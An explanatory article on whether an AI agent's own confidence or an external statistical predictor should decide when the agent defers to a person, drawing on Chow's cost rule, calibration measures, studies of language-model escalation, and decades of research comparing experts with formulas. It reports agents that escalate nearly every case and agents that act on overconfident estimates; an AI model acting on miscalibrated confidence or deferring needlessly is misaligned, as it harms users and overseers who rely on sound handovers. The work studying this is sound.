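# Should a statistical predictor or the AI model itself decide when to defer?

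## What is being decided when an AI agent defers, and who could decide it?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as searching, running code, filling in forms, sending messages and spending money. When the agent is likely to get a decision wrong and a mistake would do more harm than a delay, it should stop and hand the decision to a person or another system. Computer scientists have studied this problem under several names, including the reject option, selective prediction, learning to defer and, in recent work on agents, escalation.

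The agent can decide when to defer by estimating its own chance of success. A statistical predictor can also make the decision. This is a separate formula or model that an engineer fits to a record of past attempts, each marked as a success or a failure. Psychologists were comparing human experts with formulas long before AI agents existed, and their results are relevant to choosing between the two.

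The decision whether to defer is easy to overlook because it often leaves no trace. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?* that whenever an agent calls a tool, replies or commits a change, it has chosen not to ask. According to Shaikh (2026) in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, current systems mostly make this decision before the model starts, when a router picks which model gets the job, or after it finishes, when a checker scores the result. Shaikh proposes that systems keep deciding while the model works.

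An agent in doubt can abstain, defer or ask for clarification. Abstaining means not answering or acting. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines abstention in language models as refusing to answer a query, and counts partial forms too, such as "I can't answer, but I suppose it might be...". Deferring means abstaining and passing the case to someone else to decide. An agent that asks for clarification instead keeps the case and looks for missing information. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) base the choice on the source of the doubt. An agent told to book a flight to Portland should ask which Portland, since only the user knows. An agent that cannot tell whether a contract clause is enforceable gains little by asking a user who does not know either, and should look it up or pass the question to a lawyer.

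### The cost rule

The standard rule for how unsure an agent must be before it defers comes from C. K. Chow, an IBM researcher who studied machines that recognise printed characters. In a 1970 paper, reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), Chow let the machine refuse a character and send it for rescanning or manual inspection. The best policy is to refuse whenever the probability that the machine's best guess is correct falls below a fixed threshold. No other policy refuses less often at the same error rate.

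For an agent the derivation is short. Let p be the probability that an action succeeds, C the cost of a wrong action and c the cost of a deferral, and let a successful action cost nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Deferring costs c whatever happens. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p)C < c, that is, when

p > 1 − c/C.

The figure for c has to cover the reviewer's time, the delay from handing over, and the reviewer's own mistakes, which vary by reviewer and by case.

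Suppose a wrong action carries a loss of 20 and a deferral a loss of 1. The agent should then act only if its probability of success is above 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. Now take an agent that reports a 0.97 probability of success on a certain class of cases but succeeds on 80% of them. Based on its reported probability, the expected loss from acting is 0.03 × 20 = 0.6, which is less than 1, so it acts. The true expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4, four times the loss from deferring.

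Underconfidence does less harm than overconfidence with these values. An agent that reports a 0.90 chance of success but succeeds 99% of the time will defer, for a loss of 1, when acting would lose 0.2 on average. Underconfidence can add at most c to the expected loss on a case, here 1, while overconfidence can add up to C − c, here 19.

Chow also worked out the rate at which deferrals reduce errors. Some deferred cases would have gone well, so a deferral usually prevents less than one error on average, and this fraction falls as the system defers more. At the threshold, one more deferral prevents c/C of an error. With the prices above, 20 more deferrals prevent one error and together cost as much as that error would have. Deferrals past the threshold cost more than the errors they prevent.

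The threshold therefore depends on the task and its costs. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, give an example from content moderation, where a language model judges posts and human reviewers check the doubtful ones. They estimated the cost of a review from reviewers' time and hourly pay, and the cost of an undetected error from the customers a platform would lose. By these estimates, a review costs about 0.64 times as much as an error. Chow's rule would then set the threshold for the same model at 0.36, far below 0.95.

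The rule fits agents less well because it assumes that C and c are fixed, and they change during a long task. Lin and colleagues describe two agents with the same risk of failure. A simple question could still rescue one of them, while the other has already done something irreversible. The two cases need different responses even though p is the same, so a single threshold on risk is not enough.

### Estimate and threshold are separate faults

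An agent can defer badly because it misjudges p or because it compares p with the wrong threshold. These errors look alike from outside, but DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found a way to distinguish them. They asked eight language models, all since overtaken by newer releases, to predict outcomes such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or whether a lender would approve a loan. Each model then chose whether to implement its prediction or escalate to a human. In one condition, the prompt also stated how accurate a simple statistical rule was on cases of that kind, so the experimenters could infer the model's threshold from how often it escalated at each stated accuracy. In another condition, they left the accuracy out and used the escalation rate to infer what accuracy the model was assuming.

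The thresholds for escalating differed enormously between models. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time at about 53% accuracy, while Llama 3.3 70B's fitted escalation rate stayed above half even at 100% accuracy. These thresholds bore little relation to how accurate each model took itself to be. Mixtral 8x7B escalated most cases even though it behaved as though it were right 97% of the time, while GPT-5-mini assumed about 80% and went ahead. Anyone who only counted escalations would therefore have thought Mixtral was the less confident of the two. No prompt in this part of the experiment mentioned costs, so none of these thresholds was wrong as such.

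A further result suggests that getting a reliable probability is harder than teaching a model to compare it with a threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on worked examples of the cost calculation. When the prompt included the accuracy figure, the model made the choice with the lower expected cost practically every time, including on a kind of decision absent from its training. Without the figure, the model generated its own, and its score fell to about 84%.

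A constant bias in the estimate has the same effect as a shift in the threshold. The agent that reports 0.97 when its true success rate is 0.80 overestimates by 0.17. If it does so everywhere, its official threshold of 0.95 works as a threshold of 0.78. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that expected cost rises with the size of such a bias in either direction. Shaikh similarly concludes that, for agents that decide as they go, the estimate's calibration (its agreement with actual success rates) limits the excess cost and matters more than the router's sophistication.

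The estimate does not have to be exact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls, so with a threshold of 0.95 it makes no difference whether p is 0.96 or 0.999. An estimator can be badly wrong around 0.3 without doing harm, provided it can distinguish 0.93 from 0.97.

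That last distinction is hard to get right, though, and Chow's guarantee holds only for true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), also advises against plugging estimated probabilities into the formula. The practical alternative is to choose the threshold by trial. Bachar and colleagues tried values from 0.35 to 0.70 on cases held back from training and kept the one with the lowest cost.

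### Measuring an estimate

Stated probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the cases given an 80% chance of success do succeed. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is zero when calibration is perfect. To compute it, the analyst sorts cases into bins by stated probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the actual success rate, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases. The result depends on the number of bins and where their edges fall, and Lin and colleagues warn that this choice alone can change which of two methods looks better.

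Discrimination is a different property, the ability to score successes above failures. It is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of success and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better.

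Once a threshold is set, coverage is the share of cases the agent handles itself, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should lower selective risk. Doku (2026) proves in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that raising the threshold never increases selective risk if and only if no band of scores has a higher success rate than the cases scored above it.

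An example with 200 cases shows how these measures can differ, using the earlier penalties of 20 for an error and 1 for a deferral. An agent reports 0.99 on 100 of the cases and succeeds on 98. It reports 0.96 on the other 100 and succeeds on 40. The agent ranks the two groups correctly, but 0.96 is far too high for the second. An engineer with the record of outcomes can recalibrate the reports, replacing 0.99 with 0.98 and 0.96 with 0.40. For comparison, the last row of the table gives every case the overall success rate, 0.69.

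| Score | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Coverage at 0.95 | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported (0.99 and 0.96) | 0.84 | 0.285 | 0.287 | 100% | 31% | 1,240 |
| Refitted (0.98 and 0.40) | 0.84 | 0 | 0.130 | 50% | 2% | 140 |
| Constant (0.69) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.214 | 0% | no cases | 200 |

Both of the agent's raw numbers are above the threshold, so it acts on every case and makes 62 errors. Refitting the numbers doesn't change the order of the cases, so the AUROC stays the same, but it cuts the cost by almost nine tenths because the agent now hands over the 100 bad cases. The constant score is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between cases, and rescaling can't fix that because every case would still have the same score. Its cost is still lower than that of the agent's raw numbers because it sends every case to the reviewer.

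Standard tools for the refit, such as Platt scaling and isotonic regression, fit a curve from reported to observed rates. In this example an engineer could get the same result by leaving the numbers unchanged and raising the threshold to 0.97, which is why Hendrickx and colleagues write that an accurate ranking is often enough. Both repairs require recorded outcomes, because the correction can't be worked out from the agent's own numbers, however many it produces.

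For an agent, p usually has to be the probability that the whole task succeeds, and good estimates for single steps are not enough to determine it. Lin and colleagues give a two-step example in which one fair coin flip settles both steps. Each step succeeds half the time, so an estimate of one half is perfectly calibrated at each step, and multiplying the two estimates gives a quarter. But with these same estimates, the task succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, and never if the first needs heads and the second needs tails.

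### Who could supply the estimate

At least six sources could provide p. They differ in what they read and in what turns the reading into a number.

| Source | What it reads | What produces the number | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The case and the model's own work | The acting model, in words | Self-assessment |
| Token probabilities | The probabilities the model gives to the words of its own output | The acting model | Self-assessment |
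| Agreement between samples | Several attempts at the same case | A count of matching answers | Self-assessment |
| Probe | The model's internal activations | A small classifier, usually fitted to labelled examples | Borderline |
| Separate model | The case, the agent's work, or both | A model fitted to outcomes | External |
| Simple formula | A few recorded features | A handful of weights or a table of past rates | External |

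Stated confidence is the easiest to obtain, since anyone can ask for it. Token probabilities are available only if the model's provider releases them. One common method uses them by showing the model its own proposed answer and reading the probability it assigns to the word "True". Agreement between samples works on any model, but it costs several times as much and needs a test for whether two answers match, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. Matching is harder to test for actions because, as Lin and colleagues note, two different database queries may return the same result, while the same call may return different results on different days. Agreement counts as self-assessment because the repeated answers are sampled from the acting model's own output probabilities.

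The simplest external formula is a past success rate for cases of the same type. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju put an accuracy figure close to this in their prompts. It came from one branch of a decision tree, for instance that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. Bachar and colleagues built a larger predictor for a moderation model that answers with a single digit, standing for no, yes, not enough evidence, or a gap in the policy. They use the probabilities of the most likely digits to compute how concentrated the model's choice was, then add its stated confidence and whether it chose one of the two inconclusive answers. A regression fitted to past verdicts, right and wrong, uses these inputs to estimate the probability that the present verdict is correct, and a separate step compares that probability with the threshold.

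An external predictor can also operate without seeing the agent's output, a design Hendrickx and colleagues call a separated rejector. It can reject a case before the agent starts on it, and it works with any agent. But it has no information about where the agent makes mistakes, and engineers mostly use it to catch cases unlike any in the training data.

Probes are hard to classify as either external predictors or self-assessment. A probe resembles self-assessment because it reads the acting model's internal states, and Lin and colleagues cite evidence that these carry information about errors that never reaches the output. But an engineer usually fits the probe to examples marked true or false, and the model neither reports the resulting number nor acts on it unless someone feeds it back. One test is whether a different record of outcomes would change the estimate. It would change the probe's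 estimate but not the model's stated confidence, so most probes count as external. Some variants find their direction in the activations without any labels, and these are closer to self-assessment.

By the same test, stated confidence that an engineer has rescaled against outcomes is an external predictor with a single input. A predictor's size does not affect whether it counts as external. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) describes models of up to 27 billion parameters that assign a probability to each option on a list in a single pass, without written reasoning. For knowledge questions, one of the options is "I don't know", and its training targets come from the model's own confidence, so in that case the model is assessing itself. The same architecture would be an external predictor if it were fitted instead to another agent's successes and failures.

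A statistical predictor and the acting model can use the same evidence. Bachar and colleagues' regression uses nearly all the available signals of the acting model's uncertainty, but it is still external because past outcomes fixed the weight of each signal. The two deciders differ in how they turn evidence into a number, since the acting model weighs it afresh in each case, while a rule fitted to the record weighs it the same way every time.

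## What happened when experts were compared with formulas?

Researchers have compared these two ways of weighing evidence since the 1920s, with a human expert in place of the AI model. They call it clinical judgement when an expert, whether a doctor, a parole officer or an admissions tutor, combines facts informally in their head, and mechanical prediction when a fixed rule combines them. Mechanical prediction is also called statistical or actuarial prediction if the rule was fitted to past outcomes.

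### Burgess's parole study

The earliest known comparison followed a scandal in the Illinois prisons, which Stevenson and Cox (2026) describe in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*. Prisoners killed a deputy warden during an escape in 1926, and police who searched the office found letters showing that officials had been selling parole. The governor appointed a commission of experts, including the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who studied which facts about a prisoner were associated with success on parole.

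Burgess's 1928 report covered 3,000 paroled men, 1,000 from each of three prisons, and used 21 factors, including the type of offence, the length of the sentence, the man's age and his previous record. Each favourable factor scored 1 and each unfavourable one 0, and the prediction was the total. Some of the factors, such as the nationality of the man's father and a "social type" with labels like hobo and ne'er-do-well, would be hard to defend now. Several Illinois prisons adopted the scoring method within a few years.

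The score distinguished well between men who broke parole and men who didn't. The sociologist Karl Schuessler reprinted Burgess's table for 1,000 of the men in a history of parole prediction. Of the 68 men with 16 points or more, 1.5% broke parole, compared with 76% of the 25 men with 2 to 4 points.

Prison psychiatrists had made their own predictions about the parolees. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, compared these with the tally's predictions in a 1954 book, which is excerpted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl gives figures for two psychiatrists. Their predictions of success were right 85% and 80% of the time, slightly better than the tally's 76%. Their predictions of failure were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the tally.

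Burgess's table reproduces the tally's two hit rates almost exactly if the tally predicts failure for the 110 men with 6 points or fewer and success for the other 890. Of the 1,000 men, 285 broke parole, so predicting success for everybody would have been right about 71% of the time. The tally's 76% for predictions of success is only a small improvement on that. Predicting failure for men picked at random would have been right 28.5% of the time. The tally's 69% for predictions of failure is far higher, while one psychiatrist's 30% is hardly better than chance, assuming the men he or she judged were much like the rest.

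Burgess tested the tally on men whose outcomes were already known. This is a weakness because a formula tuned to a set of cases will look better on those cases than on new ones. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, consider the problem negligible because the sample was large, Burgess had fixed the list of factors beforehand, and the tally had no weights to tune.

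### Why both sides must answer the same cases

The psychiatrists could also mark a man as doubtful, and they did so for a sizeable share of the cases, though it's unclear from Burgess's report how many. The tally gave a prediction for every man.

An expert who can skip cases may look better than a rule without being better. Suppose that 60 of 100 cases are easy and 40 are hard. The expert is right on 90% of the easy cases and 55% of the hard ones, and the rule is right on 92% and 60%. If the expert answers only the easy cases, the expert scores 90%. The rule answers all 100 and scores 79%, although it is more accurate on both kinds of case. These scores are not comparable because the expert's coverage is 60% and the rule's is 100%. A fair test would score both on the 60 cases the expert answered, make the expert answer all 100, or let the rule skip the 40 cases it is least sure about.

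In Burgess's study, the psychiatrists had an advantage and still did much worse at predicting failure, so Meehl thought it "quite safe to favor the statistical method".

Grove and Meehl left out comparisons in which clinicians could reserve judgement while the rule had to answer, because the clinicians might have won only by avoiding the hardest cases. Where a study's description showed that "maybe" meant a middling probability, they kept the study and coded the answers as yes, maybe and no on a three-step scale. This makes the comparison of predictions fair, but it also means that their figures provide almost no evidence about whether experts choose the right cases to leave undecided, which is the skill an agent needs to defer well.

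### Meehl's two counts

Meehl's 1954 book gathered 16 to 20 comparisons of clinicians' predictions with statistical ones, depending on how strictly one chose them. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as good as the clinician's or better. The exception later turned out to rest on inflated test statistics, and Grove and Meehl reclassify it as a tie.

The studies varied widely in design and in the size of the gap. In the best known, published in 1943, Theodore Sarbin compared student counsellors with an equation for predicting the first-term grades of 162 new students at the University of Minnesota. A clerk put each student's school rank and aptitude test score into the equation, which was based on an earlier class. The counsellors had both numbers, plus an interview with the student, a personality inventory, an interest test and an eight-page form. For the 89 women, the correlation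 with actual grades was 0.69 for the counsellors' predictions and 0.70 for the equation's. For the 73 men, it was 0.35 for the counsellors' and 0.45 for the equation's.

Phyllis Wittman found a much larger gap in a 1941 study, using a 30-item scale she built to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. According to the hit rates that Grove and Meehl reproduce, the scale put about 81% of the 343 patients in the correct outcome group out of five, while the psychiatric staff did so for about 45%. Wittman had set the weights by judgement, using earlier studies. Many of the items were themselves psychiatrists' impressions, some as loose as whether a patient had an "oral-erotic" character.

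In another study in the book, skilled readers of social work case files rated several factors from a client's first interview, and a crude formula combined their ratings to predict the client's progress. In 47 new cases, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.52 with the outcome. The same readers also predicted the outcome directly from the same interviews, and these predictions were no better than chance.

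The best individual experts sometimes matched the formulas. At Harvard in 1936, three members of the dean's office and an equation each predicted the grades of 100 new students. All four sets of predictions had correlations with the actual grades in the 0.60s, and the equation ranked second. In a study of 14 counsellors and 543 students, three counsellors were more accurate than the equation, though not by a statistically significant margin, and eleven were less accurate. Meehl pointed out that in any group of mediocre guessers someone will score highest by luck, so researchers would have to follow the same people over time to learn whether the best ones stay accurate.

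Meehl repeated the count in a 1957 article, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* By then there were 27 studies. The statistical method did better in 17 of them, the two methods were about equal in 10, and the clinician did better in none.

Counts like this are rough because a study of 100 students counts as much as one of 3,000 parolees, and someone has to judge which results are ties. For example, Meehl's book treats Sarbin's result as showing no significant difference between the methods. Four decades later, Grove and Meehl reported that the same correlations showed a significant advantage for the equation among the men.

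### The meta-analysis of 136 studies

The fullest review is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000). Grove and Meehl had already described its methods and main results in 1996. The team looked for every study published in English since the 1920s that tested at least one human and one mechanical prediction of a health condition or human behaviour. They found 136 studies, containing 617 comparisons. The topics included medical diagnosis, parole violation, success in training and bankruptcy. The judges ranged from people with no experience to medical specialists, and the rules ranged from a single cut-off score to early pattern-recognition programs.

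Both sides had to make predictions about the same people. They also had to have the same information, or one side's information had to be a subset of the other's. In most studies the clinicians had everything the rule had and more, and the rule never had more than the clinicians. The clinicians' extra information could explain why they won a comparison, but not why they lost one.

The studies reported accuracy in different ways, so the team converted all the results to a common scale. They applied the arcsine transformation to hit rates and Fisher's z transformation to correlations, which keeps the margin of error roughly stable for both. They subtracted the clinician's transformed accuracy from the rule's, so zero means equal accuracy and a positive number favours the rule. A study with many comparisons contributed only its median difference, so it counted once.

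The reviewers counted a study as favouring one side if the difference was at least 0.1, a cut-off they describe as somewhat arbitrary. A difference of 0.1 is equivalent to a hit rate of 60% against 50%, or a correlation of 0.57 against 0.50. If the weaker side is right 80% of the time, it means the stronger side is right about 87% of the time.

By this standard, the rule was more accurate in 64 studies (47%), the clinician was more accurate in 8 (6%), and the two were about equally accurate in the other 64. On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, Grove and colleagues report that the rule was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of studies and the clinician in 6% to 16%.

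Later summaries can make these margins sound bigger. An online review from Palo Alto University describes the rules as having "dramatically better accuracy" in roughly a third of comparisons. A ten-point advantage in hit rate would have been enough to put a study in that group. A difference of that size could matter a great deal to a parole board handling thousands of cases, but the expert and the rule would usually have given the same answer in any single case.

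Grove and colleagues hoped to find fields in which clinicians do better, but found none. The eight studies that clinicians won came from different areas and involved different professions. Grove and Meehl attributed these wins to a combination of sampling error and the clinicians' extra information. Chance must also have contributed to some of the rule's 64 wins, but chance alone would hardly produce a split of 64 to 8 between equally good methods.

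The clinicians' training and experience made little or no difference to the gap. Clinicians did relatively worse when the data included a clinical interview, even though an interview is usually the main thing an expert has that a formula lacks. Weighted linear formulas did best among the rules, and unweighted sums like Burgess's did less well.

### Later reviews

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 2006) covers 67 studies from 56 years of research, with a focus on mental health practitioners. It found "a somewhat greater accuracy for statistical methods" overall. In the most rigorous studies, which supplied 48 effect sizes, statistical methods were 13% more accurate. The increase was 17% for predictions of violence or crime, according to the Palo Alto summary. These are relative increases, not percentage points, so a 13% increase on a hit rate of 50%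 would bring it to 56.5%.

The most recent evidence on violence and crime is a preregistered meta-analysis of 31 studies, covering 45,673 risk judgements, that directly compared risk assessment tools with unstructured judgement. Here too, the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better, and their advantage remained after the analysts allowed for the studies' risk of bias.

The main source on hiring and admissions is *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013). It covers 25 samples from 17 studies in which experts and formulas used the same or closely matched information to predict how well people would do at work or in education. Many of the experts knew the job and the organisation well.

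Kuncel and colleagues also addressed the problem raised by Burgess's tally. A regression fitted to one group of people reflects some chance patterns in that group, so it predicts less well for the next group. The team therefore made two corrected estimates for each outcome. The higher one applies if users keep refining the weights with new data, and the lower one applies if they use weights from a single sample unchanged on new people. The table shows the average correlation between predictions and outcomes.

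| Outcome | Samples | Formula, refined weights | Formula, weights from one sample | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Promotion and advancement | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

For job performance, the formulas' correlation was more than 50% higher than the experts', or about 43% higher on the lower estimate. For advancement and for academic outcomes other than grades, neither the formulas nor the experts lead on the lower estimate. The lower estimate is safer to rely on when fitting a predictor to one limited batch of records.

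The individual samples show why the correction matters. Before correction, the formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25. The widest gap, 0.78 for the formula and 0.35 for the experts, came from a sample of only 35 people. That formula drew on interviews, tests, exercises and biographical data, and a regression with many inputs and few cases is especially prone to overfitting. In the one sample where the experts did better, which was also small, faculty members rated 38 graduate students. Their ratings correlated 0.74 with later success, compared with 0.54 for the formula's scores.

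Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) observe that employers and universities have made little use of these findings. In a 1987 survey cited by Kuncel and colleagues, 2% of psychologists who assessed job candidates relied only on mechanical methods, and nearly half combined them with judgement.

### The critics' case

Critics of this research have mostly argued that the experts did not get a fair chance. The psychologist Robert Holt made this argument in 1958 and returned to it for decades. Someone who builds a formula first studies the outcome, then chooses informative measures, tries them on past cases and checks the result on new ones. The clinicians in many of the studies had done none of this. They had to predict things outside their usual work, such as college grades, from material that other people had chosen. Holt called this naive clinical prediction and wanted researchers to test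 a sophisticated version, in which the expert prepares as carefully as the statistician.

Meehl had conceded part of this in 1954, warning that readers know too little about the clinicians' skill. One comparison, for example, used the guesses of someone described only as a Bavarian physician. Only five of the studies reported results for each clinician separately. Nearly all the studies predicted success in training, reoffending, or recovery from a major psychosis. Some scored an equation on the same people it had been fitted to, which favours the equation. But eight studies used formulas whose weights came from judgement or other inefficient methods, so those formulas were weaker than they could have been.

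The hiring studies partly answer Holt's objection, because those experts were working in their own field and often had more information than the formula. But the critics' strongest evidence comes from medicine. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies of 13 conditions in which doctors and a statistical rule judged the same patients. Patients judged free of the disease might avoid further tests, so the reviewers compared how many patients the doctors and the rules each cleared, and how many of those turned out to be ill.

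Sanders and colleagues conclude that the rules were "rarely superior" to expert judgment. The rule and the experts missed similar proportions of diagnoses in 36 of the 46 comparisons. The rule missed a larger share in 8 and a smaller share in 2. It never both missed a smaller share and cleared more patients.

Requiring a win on both measures is a demanding test, however, and the overall result is closer to a draw than to a win for either side. In 9 of the 36 comparisons with similar misses, the rule cleared more patients, which is an improvement without a visible increase in misses. In 6 of the 8 comparisons in which the rule missed more, it did not have fewer false alarms, so the doctors were clearly better.

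Many of the differences came from caution rather than skill. In one study of 8,138 patients with a suspected blood clot in the lung, doctors cleared 67% and were wrong about 3.0% of those. A rule called PERC cleared only 24% and was wrong about 1.3%. The rule in effect set a stricter threshold, and the right threshold depends on how harmful a missed clot is compared with further testing, as in Chow's rule. In another study of 7,940 patients, doctors and a rule called the Wells score happened to clear nearly the same share, 68% and 69%, and their rates of missed clots were almost identical, at 3.1% and 3.2%.

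The doctors in this review had several advantages that experts in the older studies often lacked. They were diagnosing patients they had examined, in conditions they saw regularly. In 33 of the 46 comparisons they had also recorded their findings in a structured form, frequently including the items that the rule uses, which may have made them more systematic. The rules were also tested more strictly than many in the earlier literature, because Sanders and colleagues accepted a rule only if researchers had tried it in a different period, place or setting from the one in which they developed it.

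The evidence is poor, though. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. Researchers often applied the rule afterwards from patient records, possibly knowing the diagnosis, which would have made the rule look more accurate. Some studies left out enrolled patients or used one of the two methods being compared to help decide who had the disease. It is hard to tell which way these flaws skewed the results.

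Together, the reviews support a modest average advantage for formulas, which have rarely done clearly worse than experts. Bedside diagnosis is the main area where experts have done as well. Grove and Meehl also count ties in the formula's favour, because a formula usually costs less than an expert's time. That argument is weaker for AI agents because a model's stated confidence costs almost nothing, so an external predictor has to be more accurate than that stated confidence to be worth building.

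## Why do formulas tend to win, and do the reasons apply to AI models?

Psychologists have proposed three main reasons why formulas tend to beat human experts: experts judge the same case differently on different days, give facts the wrong weight, and seldom learn whether they were right. The old comparisons between formulas and experts are good evidence that an external predictor will be more accurate than an AI agent's stated confidence only if language models have the same weaknesses when they estimate their own chance of success.

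### Inconsistency

A formula always gives the same answer when given the same facts, but an expert may not. To measure how much accuracy experts lose through this inconsistency, Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, built formulas that imitated experts and compared their accuracy with the experts' own. Paul Meehl had earlier asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate 861 psychiatric patients on how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, they were, using only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression (a weighted sum of the 11 scores) to predict that psychologist's ratings. The regression never used the patients' diagnoses, so it could learn only how that psychologist weighed the scores.

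Even so, 86% of the imitations were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.31 for the imitations and 0.28 for the psychologists. When Goldberg fitted the imitations to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% were still more accurate than their psychologists.

Goldberg explains the result with an equation from earlier work on judgement. In simplified notation:

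accuracy of the imitation = G × R

accuracy of the judge = G × R × S + N

R is the accuracy of the best weighted sum. G is the correlation between that sum's predictions and the imitation's, so it measures how good the judge's weights are. S is the correlation between the imitation's predictions and the judge's ratings. N is what the judge gains from patterns that a weighted sum can't express.

The averages were 0.68 for G, 0.46 for R and 0.77 for S. The imitation's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The judge's accuracy is 0.31 × 0.77 = 0.24, plus about 0.05 for N, which is close to the observed 0.28. The psychologists lost about 0.07 by departing from their usual weights and gained back about 0.05, so some of the departures were sensible, but on balance they did more harm than good.

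Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings for each patient also removed the noise. The averages had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnosis, better than the typical imitation. Replacing the averages with a regression lowered the correlation to 0.33.

A language model doesn't get tired or bored, and with random sampling switched off it gives nearly the same reply to the same prompt. But its estimates change with the prompt's wording. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 99 trivia questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash, kept each answer fixed, and asked for the model's confidence using three equivalent wordings. The alternative wordings changed the stated confidence by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and moved it across a threshold of 0.8 for 4% to 9% of the answers. In tests of 13 models, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues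 (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found that paraphrasing a question could also switch a model between right and wrong answers, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23%.

Results differ on how serious this is. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.126 between small models' stated confidence in two different formats. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found stated confidence fairly stable when the scale or the wording of the request changed, though less so in models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. The problem therefore seems worse in smaller models.

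Averaging is much easier with a model than with 29 psychologists, since an engineer can ask the model the same question several times. But averaging doesn't remove mistakes that the model makes every time. Meyer and colleagues drew three more answers to each question, and all three matched the original wrong answer for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

Language models are therefore inconsistent too, though in a different way from people, but this is a weak reason to build an external predictor. Inconsistency lowered the accuracy of Goldberg's psychologists by only about 0.03 on balance, and an engineer can reduce a model's inconsistency by keeping the prompt fixed. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) recommends checking confidence scores under the prompt the system will use.

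### Poor weighting

Removing the noise raised the psychologists' accuracy from 0.28 to 0.31. The best weighted sum reached 0.46, and the remaining gap came from the weights the psychologists used.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argues that people are good at choosing and recording the relevant facts but bad at combining them. In one example, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then untreatable. They coded features of each biopsy and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival.

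*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a similar failure among parole interviewers in Pennsylvania. The interviewers knew each prisoner's record, and their ratings reflected it. Yet none of the ratings correlated above 0.06 with what happened in the following year. A formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and the number of recent violations of prison rules reached 0.22, which is still low.

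Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested whether formulas win because they have the best weights. They drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each of five earlier studies. They put all the facts on a common scale and fixed only the sign of each weight, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in a student's favour. They also tried giving every fact the same weight. The table shows the correlations between the predictions and the true outcomes.

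| What was predicted | Judges | Imitations of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
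| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Random weights matched or beat the average judge in all five studies, and equal weights did better still. Random weights also did about as well as the imitations overall, so the imitations' success in Goldberg's result doesn't show that the judges had good weights. The judges only needed to know whether each fact should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that predicting well mostly means choosing the right facts and adding them up.
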